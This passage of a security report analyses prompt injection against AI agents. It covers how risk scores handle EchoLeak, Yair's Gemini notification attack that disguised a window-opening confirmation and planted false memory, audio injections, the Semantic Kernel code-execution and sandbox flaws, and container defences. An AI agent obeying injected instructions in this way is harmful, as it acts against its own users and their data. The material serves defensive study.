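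EchoLeak was alarming because a stranger could reach private data without an account or a click, and CVSS captures that. However, it does not measure how often the attack works. CVSS rates complexity as low when an attacker can expect repeatable success, which describes prompt injection poorly. High complexity would not fit either, since it is meant for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, and an attacker who can send a hundred emails has little reason to care that most of them fail.

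A base score also doesn't depend on whose assistant it is. Confidentiality impact is rated "high" whether Copilot can read a trainee's mailbox or a finance director's. *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, by the security company SOC Prime, describes settings that stop Copilot from processing external emails or emails with sensitivity labels, though they make it less useful. Those settings change how much an attacker can obtain, but the published score stays at 9.3. CVSS has optional environmental ratings that adjust a score for one organisation, but each customer would have to work them out.

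CVSS 3.1 also doesn't distinguish the window attack from one that switches on a lamp. On a plausible reading, both are network attacks of low complexity that need no account, require user interaction, change scope, and affect only integrity. Both score 4.7 if one unauthorised command counts as a low loss of integrity and 7.4 if it counts as a high one. The TARA separates them, though only roughly, because it rates the effect on the person at home.

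EchoLeak's record also includes an EPSS score, a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The score was about 7% in a late-2026 reading on GCVE, but Microsoft had fixed the service for every customer more than a year earlier, so the score is of little use for judging present danger.

The classification also fits poorly. Microsoft first filed EchoLeak under command injection and now files it under the broader category of injection. Both categories describe a failure to neutralise special elements, such as the punctuation in an SQL attack, but an ordinary English sentence has no such elements. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a June advisory, places another Copilot flaw under command injection. Each fix closed a particular route, which the CVE system handles well, but the system has no entry for the underlying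 weakness, which is that Copilot reads strangers' text and its user's requests in one context.

### OWASP's proposal for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing AIVSS, a scoring system that takes an agent's abilities into account. AppSec Adventures' blog post *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (November 2025) described AIVSS as a draft, with version 1.0 expected in 2026. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

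Assessors start from a CVSS 4.0 score. That version replaces the disputed scope rating with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems that the attack reaches. They then score ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. Among the features are its freedom to act without human approval, the power of its tools, its saved memory, and how much its behaviour varies when the input stays the same. The sum determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the assessor adds:

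uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of features / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw under active attack, 0.97 for one with a working demonstration and 0.5 for one that is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or absent defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

In OWASP's example of context manipulation, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a public-relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal data. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the features add up to 7.5. The uplift of 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06 is added to the CVSS score, giving a final AIVSS score of 8.9, just short of critical. In another example, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift an assistant's goal gradually until it gives inaccurate answers. This attack scores 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1, or high, under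 AIVSS.

The second result is hard to accept, because OWASP gives this assistant a 0 for tools. If it had broad, powerful tools and nothing else changed, the score would rise only to 7.8. An assessor would presumably also raise the CVSS score, since the assistant could do more damage, but tools are only one of the ten features in the uplift. The formula also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores between 2.1 and 9.4, but all ten end up at 7.1 or higher, and seven are critical. OWASP chose serious risks for these examples and assumed weak defences, so scores for ordinary findings may be more spread out.

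AIVSS accounts for unpredictable behaviour, but only as a factor that raises the score. This is reasonable for a defender, who cannot be sure that a system passing a test today will pass it tomorrow. Like the TARA, however, AIVSS leaves out the attack success rate.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores across findings because the scale is ordinal. A 6 is worse than a 5, but the step between them has no fixed size. The same objection applies to OWASP's own sum of ten features and to the TARA's mean of six factors, in which the step from a laptop to a server counts as much as the step from a day's preparation to a week's. OWASP recommends relying on the severity bands instead of the decimals, and is working on a companion method that uses decision trees.

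When the uplift is much larger than the original CVSS score, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's tools, autonomy and memory and adding human oversight, since a patch would leave most of the risk in place. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor for defences provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. Assessors may use it only for defences validated under realistic conditions. With this factor, no score can exceed 6.7, which is medium. The Gemini study also rates an open window as medium with all five defences in place. For untested defences, the lowest factor allowed is 0.83, which reduces the score for OWASP's example of an agent tricked into infecting internal systems from 9.9 to 8.2, which is still high.

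## Google's defences and the notification attack that followed

In June 2025, nearly four months after Nassi and colleagues reported the calendar attacks, Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*. It describes how Google protects Gemini with a model trained to resist injected instructions and five further layers of protection around it. By mid-August, Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the calendar attacks, had found a way past the new defences using an ordinary messaging notification. His attack is a rough test of the study's estimate that good defences would make such attacks unlikely.

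### Five layers around the model

The outermost layer consists of content classifiers, machine-learning models separate from Gemini that scan emails and files for malicious instructions. If they find any, Google's software removes the hostile item or blocks the whole response. Google built the classifiers from a catalogue of attacks it had compiled with outside researchers through its bug-reward programme. Only this layer can keep a hostile calendar title out of the orchestrator's context, but a classifier can miss text that doesn't resemble its training examples. Google was still rolling the classifiers out in June 2025.

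In case an attack gets past its other defences, Google surrounds outside content with text reminding the model to carry out the user's task and ignore instructions in the content, a technique it calls "security thought reinforcement". The reminders are only additional text in the same context, so they make the model less likely to obey an attacker but don't rule it out.

Links get stricter treatment because ordinary software, not the model, decides how to handle them. Displaying an image can also leak data through a web address, because it requires a request to the server that holds the image. Google's software does not display images from outside addresses, so Google considers Gemini immune to the image-based theft used in EchoLeak. The software also removes links that Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, marks as suspicious. These rules make data theft harder,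 but they don't prevent an attack that opens a window, because that requires no link.

Gemini requires the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. This can stop a tool call even after injected text has steered the model, provided the user knows what they are confirming.

Finally, when one of the defences blocks something, Gemini shows a notice with a link to a help page. The user can then watch for similar attacks, but gets no notice of an attack that every layer missed. Nassi and colleagues recommended that the assistant report every operation it has carried out and offer a button to reverse it, so that a user would find out if an attack had opened a window.

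### How much the training helped

According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, an automated system generated injections that sought sensitive information, and Google also trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them and answer the user's original request.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in two ways in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They first used a large, fixed set of attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, a fall of about 80%. They then let the attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5, and the success rate was only about 47% lower than on Gemini 2.0, averaged over three attack techniques. The improvement extended to a calendar scenario that was not in the training data.

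The second figure better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, since that attacker will adjust the text to whatever model is in use. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against the defences of the earlier model, Gemini 2.0, in 16 of 24 cases.

Both Gemini 2.5 results are for the model without the other layers, so the complete product should do better. Google's June account gives no success rate for the layers combined.

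### From the calendar to notifications

*Gemini's Secret Affair*, published by SafeBreach on 3 June 2026, describes Yair's attack on Gemini's voice assistant on Android, where the Utilities agent can read the user's notifications aloud. A message sent through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or Signal produces a notification that contains the sender's text, so anyone who can message the victim can put text in the assistant's context. The attacker no longer has to get an invitation onto a calendar. The victim still has to ask Gemini to read the notifications, which people are most likely to do when they can't look at the phone, for example while driving.

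Yair could do harm without any tool call. He made Gemini announce a fake message from the victim's manager, asking the victim to upload documents to a shared folder. In another version, the attacker did not need to know any of the victim's contacts, because Gemini took a real sender's name from the other notifications. A driver has little reason to doubt such a message, because the assistant normally reads messages accurately.

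Home devices were harder to attack. Yair tried the delayed trigger that had worked in the calendar attacks, but Gemini refused every attempt. SafeBreach doesn't say how many attempts he made, but Google had evidently blocked that method.

### A "yes" to a different question

Yair then looked for circumstances in which Gemini would still open the window. It did so when the user asked directly, and when Gemini asked whether to open the window and the user said yes. He inferred that Google's software compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last output and allowed the action if the "yes" made sense as an answer. The Hacker News, an online security publication, notes that he worked this out from outside, by black-box testing, so the actual mechanism may differ.

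This kind of check relies on the system's record of the conversation, but a voice assistant's output can include material that the user doesn't hear or can't understand. Yair made Gemini produce an output that contained a question about the window, but the user took in only a harmless question. When the user said yes to the harmless question, the system treated the reply as permission to open the window. Yair calls this "Fake Context Alignment".

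The user did consent, but the attacker changed what the consent was for. A careful user would have given the same answer, because nothing they saw or heard mentioned a window. The weakness is therefore different from the familiar problem of users who approve requests too readily.

Asking for confirmation more often would not have helped, since the attacker could have disguised each question in the same way. In a more secure design, the software that opens the window would word the question instead of the model. It could name the device and the action in a fixed sentence, in the user's own language, and accept only a reply to that sentence. This would add a step to a voice conversation, but injected text could not influence what the user heard.

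### What the attack could do

Once the confirmation check was satisfied, Yair regained most of the abilities from the calendar attacks. SafeBreach says these included controlling connected windows, boilers and lights, and opening web pages that could reveal the phone's approximate location or start a download.

Yair also made the phone join a Zoom meeting and stream video. Google had since made Gemini refuse to open addresses that Safe Browsing did not recognise as safe. This defence failed because it covered the address in the link but not where that address redirected the phone. For the demonstration, Yair set up the test phone so that SafeBreach's own domain led to a local server. A real attacker would have needed a domain with a clean record, which SafeBreach considers easy to obtain.

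The list doesn't include the theft of calendar titles and email subjects. SafeBreach doesn't explain why, but Yair found that Gemini also seemed to reject web addresses with extra parameters, and such a rule would make it harder to send data out in an address.

The attack went further than its predecessor in two ways. It made Gemini store a false name for the user, "Danny", in its saved memory and schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. Yair writes that the team had never achieved either with its earlier delayed trigger, although Rehberger had written to Gemini's saved memory with a similar technique in February 2025. Saved memory belongs to the user's account, so an entry planted through a phone could affect Gemini on the same person's computer or smart speaker.

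Yair reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, 89 days later, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated it. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives the same account of the fix. According to The Hacker News, there is no evidence that anyone used the technique in real attacks, and SafeBreach lists no CVE number for it. Google made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. To avoid the attack route entirely, users can disconnect Utilities or withdraw the Google app's permission to read notifications.

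The reported fix acts on the hostile text before it reaches the model. Neither Google's confirmation nor SafeBreach's account mentions a change to the check on the user's "yes". If Google left that check unchanged, a message that the improved classifier missed could exploit the same misunderstanding.

### Re-scoring the residual risk

Nassi and colleagues based their residual score on an attacker with a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge and months to prepare. Yair learned how Google's check behaved by trial and error on the live assistant, and his account mentions neither a cluster nor inside knowledge. The table shows scores for his window attack on the study's six factors.

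| Factor | Study's estimate with defences | Notification attack | Assumption behind the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 1 | 3 | A laptop and a phone |
| Expertise | 1 | 2 | A computing degree, as for the calendar attack |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | The attacker can send a message at any time |
| Knowledge | 0 | 2 | The victim's phone number or messaging account |
| Preparation time | 0 | 1 | A few weeks of trial and error |
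| User interaction | 2 | 2 | The user asks for notifications and gives a short reply |
| Total | 7 | 13 | |
| Mean | 1.17 (unlikely) | 2.17 (likely) | |

The new likelihood is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 6 = 2.17. An open window still has a critical impact, so its risk on the study's matrix is very high instead of the predicted medium. The risk for the boiler, the lights and the user's location rises from the predicted low to high, the same level as with no defences, because "likely" and "very likely" attacks of moderate impact have the same risk on the matrix.

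Preparation time is the least certain score because SafeBreach doesn't report how long the work took. Yair's report came about nine weeks after Google described its defences, but he may have started earlier, and some of the defences may have been in place before June. If he needed several months, the preparation score falls to 0 and the mean to 2.0. Also lowering expertise to 1, because Yair is a professional who had already attacked the same product, brings the mean to 1.83, which still counts as likely. The total of 13 would have to fall by six points to return to the study's "unlikely".

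These scores weaken the estimate without refuting it, because the defences Google had deployed differed from those the study scored. Both sets include blocking chains of tools and asking for confirmation, but the study also counted A/B testing, and Google's June account contains nothing like it. The stricter version of the study's control-flow rule, which bars the assistant from launching agents after it has read outside data, would have blocked Yair's attack. It would also have blocked a legitimate request from a user who listened to a message from a family member who was cold and then asked Gemini to turn on the heating.

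The case is directly relevant to the weaker version of the rule and to A/B testing, since both rely on the user's confirmation. The study credited these defences without examining whether an attacker could control how the user understands the question. If the assistant asks the question in its own output, as Gemini did, several layers of defence can fail together.

Preparation time also depends on whether the attacker has to discover the technique or can copy it. An attacker with a published, working method would need less than a day, which raises the mean to 2.5, the same as for the undefended assistant. Yair published more than six months after Google confirmed its fix, so copying his method should no longer work. The new score therefore applies to Gemini between the summer and November of 2025. The effort needed to evade the improved classifier is unknown.

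### What Google has added since

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes the protections for an agent that browses websites on the user's behalf. The main addition is the User Alignment Critic, a second model built with Gemini that reviews each action before the browser carries it out and rejects those that do not serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but not the raw web page, so text on the page cannot influence it directly. The design draws partly on CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions.

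A critic of this kind might well have stopped the notification attack, since opening a window is unrelated to reading messages. But that would depend on whether it treated the user's "yes" as a new goal. And Chrome's critic reviews actions in the browser, not commands to a voice assistant.

Chrome's designers also planned to limit each task to two lists of websites, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Content from other sites would not reach the model. At launch, Chrome used a simpler version with a single list. The agent asks for confirmation before it visits certain banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before making purchases or sending messages. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating breaches of these boundaries. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) adds that Chrome's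 browsing history labels the pages an agent has opened, which helps an employer reconstruct what happened.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a cycle of finding attacks on Gmail, Docs and the other Workspace apps, generating variants of them and retraining the defences. A central policy engine holds the rules on links, confirmations and chains of tools, so engineers can block a new attack by changing a setting before they retrain a model. Gavish reports a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic attack data, which is training material. Google also simulates attacks with and without each defence, which would show how many get through, but Gavish does not give the results.

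Some newer checks are closer to what the notification case requires. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an Action Safety Agent that sits between Gemini's planning model and outside websites and apps. Before an action that would change something, the agent compares the user's original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the action. It asks for explicit confirmation of high-impact actions even when the user has chosen "Always allow". Another component, Policy Guardian, inspects commands and scripts before they run. Fixed rules outside the model restrict the addresses Gemini can open, on the reasoning that no detector catches every injection. Google's guidance for developers of browser agents, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, likewise calls it "impossible to guarantee safety inside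 the model itself".

On some Android phones, Gemini can now operate other apps by reading and tapping their screens. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* promises that Gemini will work only in apps the user has allowed and will show an indicator the whole time. Google also plans to record which assistants used which apps in the previous 24 hours. Its help page, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, warns that an injection could make Gemini place an order or change a delivery address, and that the safeguards do not guarantee protection. The page calls monitoring the task the most important protection. That advice is hard to reconcile with a feature that works in the background, and it would not have helped the people most exposed to Yair's attack, who were listening to the phone instead of looking at it.

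### Instructions hidden in sound

Listening closely may not be enough to notice an attack either. In a study for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings slightly, in ways that resemble the echo of a room. When a user gave such a recording to a model that processes audio directly, the model did what the attacker wanted, whatever the user had asked. Average success rates across 13 models ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the attacker's aim, though one model was much more resistant. The method requires access to a model's internal parameters, but recordings made with openly available models also worked on commercial voice agents. Of the recordings that had already succeeded on the open models, 58% made a Microsoft agent misuse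 a tool, and 65% and 41% did so with two Mistral agents. Warning the model in its prompt did little to stop most attacks, and asking it to check its own answers caught only 28%. A detector that examined the model's internal attention caught 93%, but only 69% once the attacker adapted. In one test, the computation took between half an hour and two hours on two graphics processors, far less than the cluster and months assumed in the Gemini study. However, Chen and colleagues did not test phones or smart speakers, and they judged how noticeable the changes were from acoustic measurements, without human listeners.

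## Assistants on personal computers: Windows agents and OpenClaw

Gemini could open a window or start Zoom because Google had built tools for operating home devices and opening links. An assistant that can run commands on a personal computer can do much more. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that a program normally inherits all the permissions of the Windows account that starts it. The same is true of any command shell (a program that carries out typed commands) that the program opens. An agent that runs this way can read its owner's tax returns, the keys that log in to other servers, and the browser cookies that keep websites signed in.

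Since late 2025, Microsoft has been building environments in Windows where an agent can work with fewer permissions than its user. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, depends on the user to set such limits. People install it themselves and connect it to their files, a shell, messaging accounts and sometimes home devices.

### A second account on the same PC

The first agent to use Microsoft's new features was Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through apps much as a person would. It depends on a Windows setting described in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). With the setting on, Windows can give each agent its own account and a workspace, which is a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in the original session. Because Windows treats the agent as another user, anyone who shuts down the PC during a task may see a warning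 that someone else is still using it, which Microsoft lists as a known issue.

A separate account is useful because Windows already restricts what one user can do with another user's files. The agent's account can request access to only six of the user's personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. These exclude the folders where browsers usually keep their cookies, but include those where most people keep private documents. Access includes writing, so a hijacked agent could alter or delete the documents as well as read them. The agent can also use any app installed for all users and any folder open to everyone with an account on the PC.

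At first, Windows gave agents access to all six folders when the setting was on, and users could limit that access only by turning the setting off. In preview versions from December 2025, Windows asks for consent by default, and the user can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. Microsoft describes these options as applying to the six folders as a group, so someone who wants an agent to sort the invoices in Downloads would also have to give it access to Documents.

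Agents can also reach apps and system tools through connectors, small servers that offer an app's functions to an agent. Windows runs registered connectors inside the workspace by default. Their traffic passes through a proxy that handles consent, keeps audit records and enforces containment.

In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promises to defend the workspace's security boundaries under its usual servicing criteria. A flaw that let an agent break into the user's session could qualify for a security patch. An injected instruction that made the agent delete a file in Documents would not cross a boundary, because the agent had permission to write there.

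Logging has a similar limit. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced an agent ID, distinct from the user's, so that administrators can audit every action an agent takes. Microsoft's design principles also call for a log that reveals any tampering. An administrator can tell from such a log that the agent, rather than the user, deleted a file, but not whether the agent was following the user's request or a sentence in somebody else's document. That information is missing in every confused deputy case.

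### What Windows turns on by default

The experimental setting is off by default, according to Microsoft's documentation, last revised in December 2025. Only an administrator can turn it on, but doing so enables it for everyone who uses the PC, so one person can make the decision for a whole family that shares a computer.

Microsoft asks people to read about the risks before they enable an agent. It warns that "cross-prompt injection", its name for indirect prompt injection, can arrive through a document or an app's interface and lead to data theft or the installation of malware. This is an unusually direct warning for a company to give about its own feature, and it implies that the interface of any app the agent looks at could be used for an attack.

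In April 2026, Microsoft began adding support for agents to the taskbar and to Windows Search. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* reports that this support is also optional and off by default. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, now offers all Windows customers protection against prompt injection, but it gives no detection rate.

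These defaults are weak evidence about the risk from other companies' agents. The experimental setting provides the separate account and the workspace but has no AI capabilities of its own, so leaving it off keeps Copilot Actions from working but doesn't restrict an agent that a user downloads from elsewhere. Even Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a typical coding agent as running in the user's own session, although the agent's tool calls can run inside containers.

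### From a hotel search to a command shell

Injected text can reach even functions that nobody meant to give an agent. In May, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws that allowed this in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for connecting models to tools. Microsoft had already fixed both flaws, and neither involved memory corruption.

To demonstrate one of the flaws, Microsoft's researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the agent goes through these steps:

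1. The model calls the search tool and passes it the city name, "Paris".
2. The framework writes a short line of Python code that selects hotels whose city matches the name. It does this by pasting the name between two quotation marks.
3. The framework runs that line of code.

An attacker who could influence the agent's input could make the model pass a "city" that closed the quotation marks early and continued with Python code. The framework would then run that code as part of the search.

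The framework's developers had foreseen this danger and added three checks. The framework accepted only a single expression, rejected code that contained any of a list of dangerous names, and ran the code that passed without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past all three checks with code that fitted into one expression, used names missing from the list, and reached the operating system through ordinary Python objects, without built-in functions. The code opened the Calculator app on the computer running the agent, a common way to show that an attacker could have started any program.

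This attack used a prompt injection to get the model to pass on the hostile city name, then exploited an ordinary software flaw. The framework pasted the name into code, the same mistake that makes SQL injection possible. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw can be fixed reliably. Instead of relying on a list of forbidden names, Microsoft now permits only safe operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and keeps a blocklist as an extra layer. Someone can still try to trick the repaired agent into searching for the wrong city, but the search should no longer run a program.

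The other flaw let an attacker escape a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code that might be harmful. Semantic Kernel can run an agent's Python code in a container in Microsoft's cloud, separate from the computer that hosts the agent. Helper functions on the host move files in and out of the container. A developer had accidentally labelled the download function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on the host to save the file. Without breaking the container, an injection could make the agent write a malicious script inside it and then download the script into the host's folder of programs that Windows starts when a user signs in.

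The upload function could do the reverse, copying the host's passwords or keys into the container. Microsoft removed the label from the download function, so the model can no longer call it. Microsoft also added checks on file locations for developers who use these functions in their own code.

Microsoft attributes both flaws to the design of agents and tools, because the model only turned language into tool calls, as intended. That describes the model fairly, but pasting unchecked text into code and mislabelling a function are also programming mistakes, with CVE numbers and patches. The evidence is limited, because Microsoft's researchers attacked an agent they had built themselves and give no success rate. The hotel attack also worked only on agents that used a particular search component with its default settings.

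Even so, the hotel agent is a problem for any method that rates tools by their purpose. On the Gemini study's scales, an assessor would probably rate the harm from a manipulated hotel search as minor. If the attack were "likely", the study's matrix would make that a medium risk, whereas control of the host computer would have a critical impact and be a very high risk. The NCSC's advice to imagine the attacker using the assistant's tools directly would help an assessor identify the higher risk only if they knew everything the search tool would accept. Microsoft therefore recommends treating every value that the model can influence as if the attacker had supplied it.

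### What a container can stop

Microsoft's more general answer is Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, which it previewed in June 2026 and released on 7 October. A developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and the operating system blocks everything else. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the October announcement, states the principle that an agent "cannot be its own security authority". Neither the model nor any code it writes can extend the list.

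The announcement gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the website's files and read the live server's settings, but the container should stop it from changing those settings. In the example, the agent makes an honest mistake and decides that editing the server is the quickest way to finish. The container's limits apply whatever the reason for an action, so they would stop a hijacked agent in the same way. This is an advantage over classifiers and trained resistance, which depend on recognising an attack.

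In the same example, a container can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. Suppose an injected instruction tells the coding agent to copy the server's settings, including any passwords in them, into a page of the website. The agent is allowed to read the settings and write to the website, so the container wouldn't block either step. Preventing the leak would require a rule about how permissions can be combined, and CaMeL addresses this kind of problem.

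MXC comes in several strengths, which Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes:

- Process containers are light and fast, and suit code that a model has just written.
- Session containers give an agent its own account, desktop and clipboard for longer tasks.
- Linux containers run Linux development tools inside Windows.
- Micro-virtual machines use the processor's hardware to isolate riskier work, and are still experimental.

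How well a container protects against a manipulated agent also depends on what the developer puts inside it. Developers can contain the whole agent, or only its plugins, its tools or the code it generates. The Semantic Kernel download flaw shows the risk of containing only part of an agent. The container isolated the code inside it, but the model could call a function outside it.

In the June version of the project's code repository, Microsoft warned that some of the preview's policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat an MXC profile as a security boundary. It promised to correct those policies before making MXC more widely available. On Windows, the preview also could not filter network connections by destination; the October release includes rules for network destinations. InfoQ (2026) found early outside commentators reluctant to call MXC a finished security product.

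A strict policy often blocks something the agent needs, so MXC has two modes to help developers adjust the rules. "Learning" mode blocks forbidden operations and records them. "Permissive" mode records them but lets them through, unless another Windows protection stops them. Permissive mode is convenient for finding out what an agent uses, but a hijacked agent could carry out forbidden operations during the trial. A developer who then approved everything in the record could make the attacker's access permanent.

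For companies, Microsoft also offers Windows 365 for Agents, which runs the agent on a separate cloud PC. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* (2026), agents there can operate browsers, files and company systems, including old programs that previously only a person at a screen could use. If an attacker takes over the agent, the company can discard the cloud PC. That protects the employee's own computer, but it doesn't recall emails the agent sent or restore customer records it changed.

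### OpenClaw with and without a container

OpenClaw has two main parts on a user's machine. The gateway connects the model to the user's messaging accounts, and a node carries out actions on a device. Microsoft says both can now run inside the MXC sandbox on Windows, and a companion app helps users set them up. Without a sandbox, OpenClaw's commands run with the permissions of the account that started it.

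Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to summarize the day's email, and one email contains hostile instructions that the model follows. If OpenClaw runs in the user's own account, the instructions can make it open a shell, collect the keys and browser cookies on the computer, and send them to any server. They can also make it install a program that starts at every sign-in. The attacker then no longer needs the assistant, and deleting the email would not remove the program.

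If OpenClaw runs in a container that permits only one working folder and connections to the user's mail, messaging and home-device services, the shell can't read the keys, which are outside the folder. It also can't contact the attacker's server or install a program that outlasts the container. But the hostile instructions can still make OpenClaw forward private emails to the attacker, because it needs the mail service to do its job and the container's network rules don't restrict who receives the emails. They can also make it write to the user's friends or turn on the heating.

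The container therefore limits an attacker to misusing a few accounts instead of taking over the computer. That may remove most of the risk for a coding agent with no access to email, but a large part remains for an assistant that people install because it can use their accounts. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that nothing escapes the container and that the hostile text has already steered the model.

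| Where the agent runs | Files it can reach | What hostile instructions could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own account | Everything the user can open | Almost anything the user could do, including installing programs |
| A Windows agent workspace | Six personal folders, if the user consents, and shared folders | Read, change or delete those files, and use apps installed for everyone |
| An MXC process container | Those the policy lists | Misuse the listed files and any service the agent may contact |
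| A cloud PC | Those on the cloud PC and in the company systems it uses | Misuse those systems, but not the employee's computer |

Add-ons pose a different danger because the user installs them on purpose. An add-on that contains a malicious program is ordinary malware, and it does harm even if the model never reads it. An add-on can also consist of written instructions for the model, and if these are hostile, they are context manipulation. A virus scanner may catch the malicious program, but it won't recognise hostile instructions in plain English. A container limits the harm from both in the same way, provided the developer has put the add-ons inside it.

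Microsoft names OpenClaw, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex among the products that support MXC, while support in Anthropic's Claude Code is still to come. Clubic points out that MXC protects agents on Windows 11 only in applications that have adopted it, and only for the tasks those applications isolate.

### Who assesses the risk

For Copilot Actions, Microsoft does much of the assessment. It has decided which folders an agent can ask for, left the feature off by default and published its warning. The administrator of the PC then decides whether the benefit is worth the remaining risk.

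A company's security team can set policies for agents centrally through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, but it still has to decide what those policies should contain. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) notes that Windows enforces the rules in MXC, but the employer has to choose which folders a customer-service agent may open and who answers for its mistakes. In October, Microsoft had not yet released the Intune controls for MXC containers or the feature that uses Entra, its identity service, to separate an agent's activity from its user's.

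The security team also has to know that an agent is there. Microsoft's Agent 365, a management product for companies, can look for agents that employees have installed on their own PCs, starting with OpenClaw. Employees may install agents without permission. In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, cited by Exame, 66% of 1,250 professionals at companies with revenue above $500 million had used AI tools against company policy. The question covered AI tools in general, so the figure doesn't measure how many had given an agent control of a work computer.

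Someone who installs OpenClaw at home has to assess the risk alone, deciding which accounts to connect and whether to use a container, usually without a list of assets or any estimate of how often attacks succeed. Home users are at the greatest disadvantage compared with companies after something has gone wrong. For the hotel-search flaw, Microsoft advises customers to work out how long they ran the vulnerable version, search their records from that period for suspicious programs the agent started, and replace any passwords or access tokens it could reach. A company that monitors its computers can follow this advice, but a home user who installs the update and changes passwords probably still has no records to search and no security team to ask.

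### Permission prompts and sandboxes

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which leaves part of the risk assessment to the user. One of Microsoft's stated goals is that users approve every request for their data and every action an agent takes. An agent that clicks and types through a long task would then have to ask constantly. People who see the same question repeatedly tend to approve it without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. The option to always allow folder access stops those requests, but the user then no longer reviews them.

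Reading each prompt carefully would not fully solve the problem. When Windows asks whether an agent may use the six folders, the request could come from the user's task or from an instruction in a web page the agent has just opened. If the prompt is the same in both cases, a careful user has no basis for answering differently. Yair's attack on Gemini exploited a user who was answering the wrong question, but a Windows user may lack the information needed to answer even the right one.

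Microsoft also wants users to be able to review and approve an agent's whole plan, which replaces many small decisions with one that people are more likely to think about. But the user approves the plan before the agent reads the emails or web pages the task requires. If hostile text then changes what the agent does, the approval helps only if something outside the model stops the agent from departing from the plan.

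A sandbox requires fewer decisions from the user because the developer or administrator makes most of them in advance. A sandboxed coding agent can edit files and run tests inside its working folder without asking. It asks only before going beyond these limits, which should be rare enough that the user notices the request. The boundary has to fit the task, because one that is too narrow brings back the frequent questions, and one that is too wide lets the agent do harm without asking. Few home users will write their own list of permitted files and network destinations, so their protection depends largely on the agent developer's defaults.

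## How OpenAI and Anthropic measure attacks on computer-using agents

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publish success rates for attacks on agents that operate browsers and desktops. Most of these rates appear in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Microsoft gave no success rates for attacks on its Windows agents, and the Gemini study gave none for its attacks through calendar invitations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rates fell sharply during 2026, but a rate means little unless the reader knows who attacked, how many times they tried and what they counted as a success.

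### From a planted email to a success rate

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one example from tests of the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. To make the agent resign on the user's behalf, the attacker plants an email in the inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. In OpenAI's demonstration, the agent came across this email while working on the task, sent the letter, and never wrote the out-of-office reply, so the attack counts as a success.

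Testers repeat this with many tasks and many versions of the hostile text, then divide the successes by the attempts. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes browser tests in which a program checks whether the harmful action took place. Anthropic chose test environments in which the agent always sees the attack, so the result is the chance that an agent obeys hostile text it has read. A user's risk also depends on how often the agent comes across such text, which the tests don't measure.

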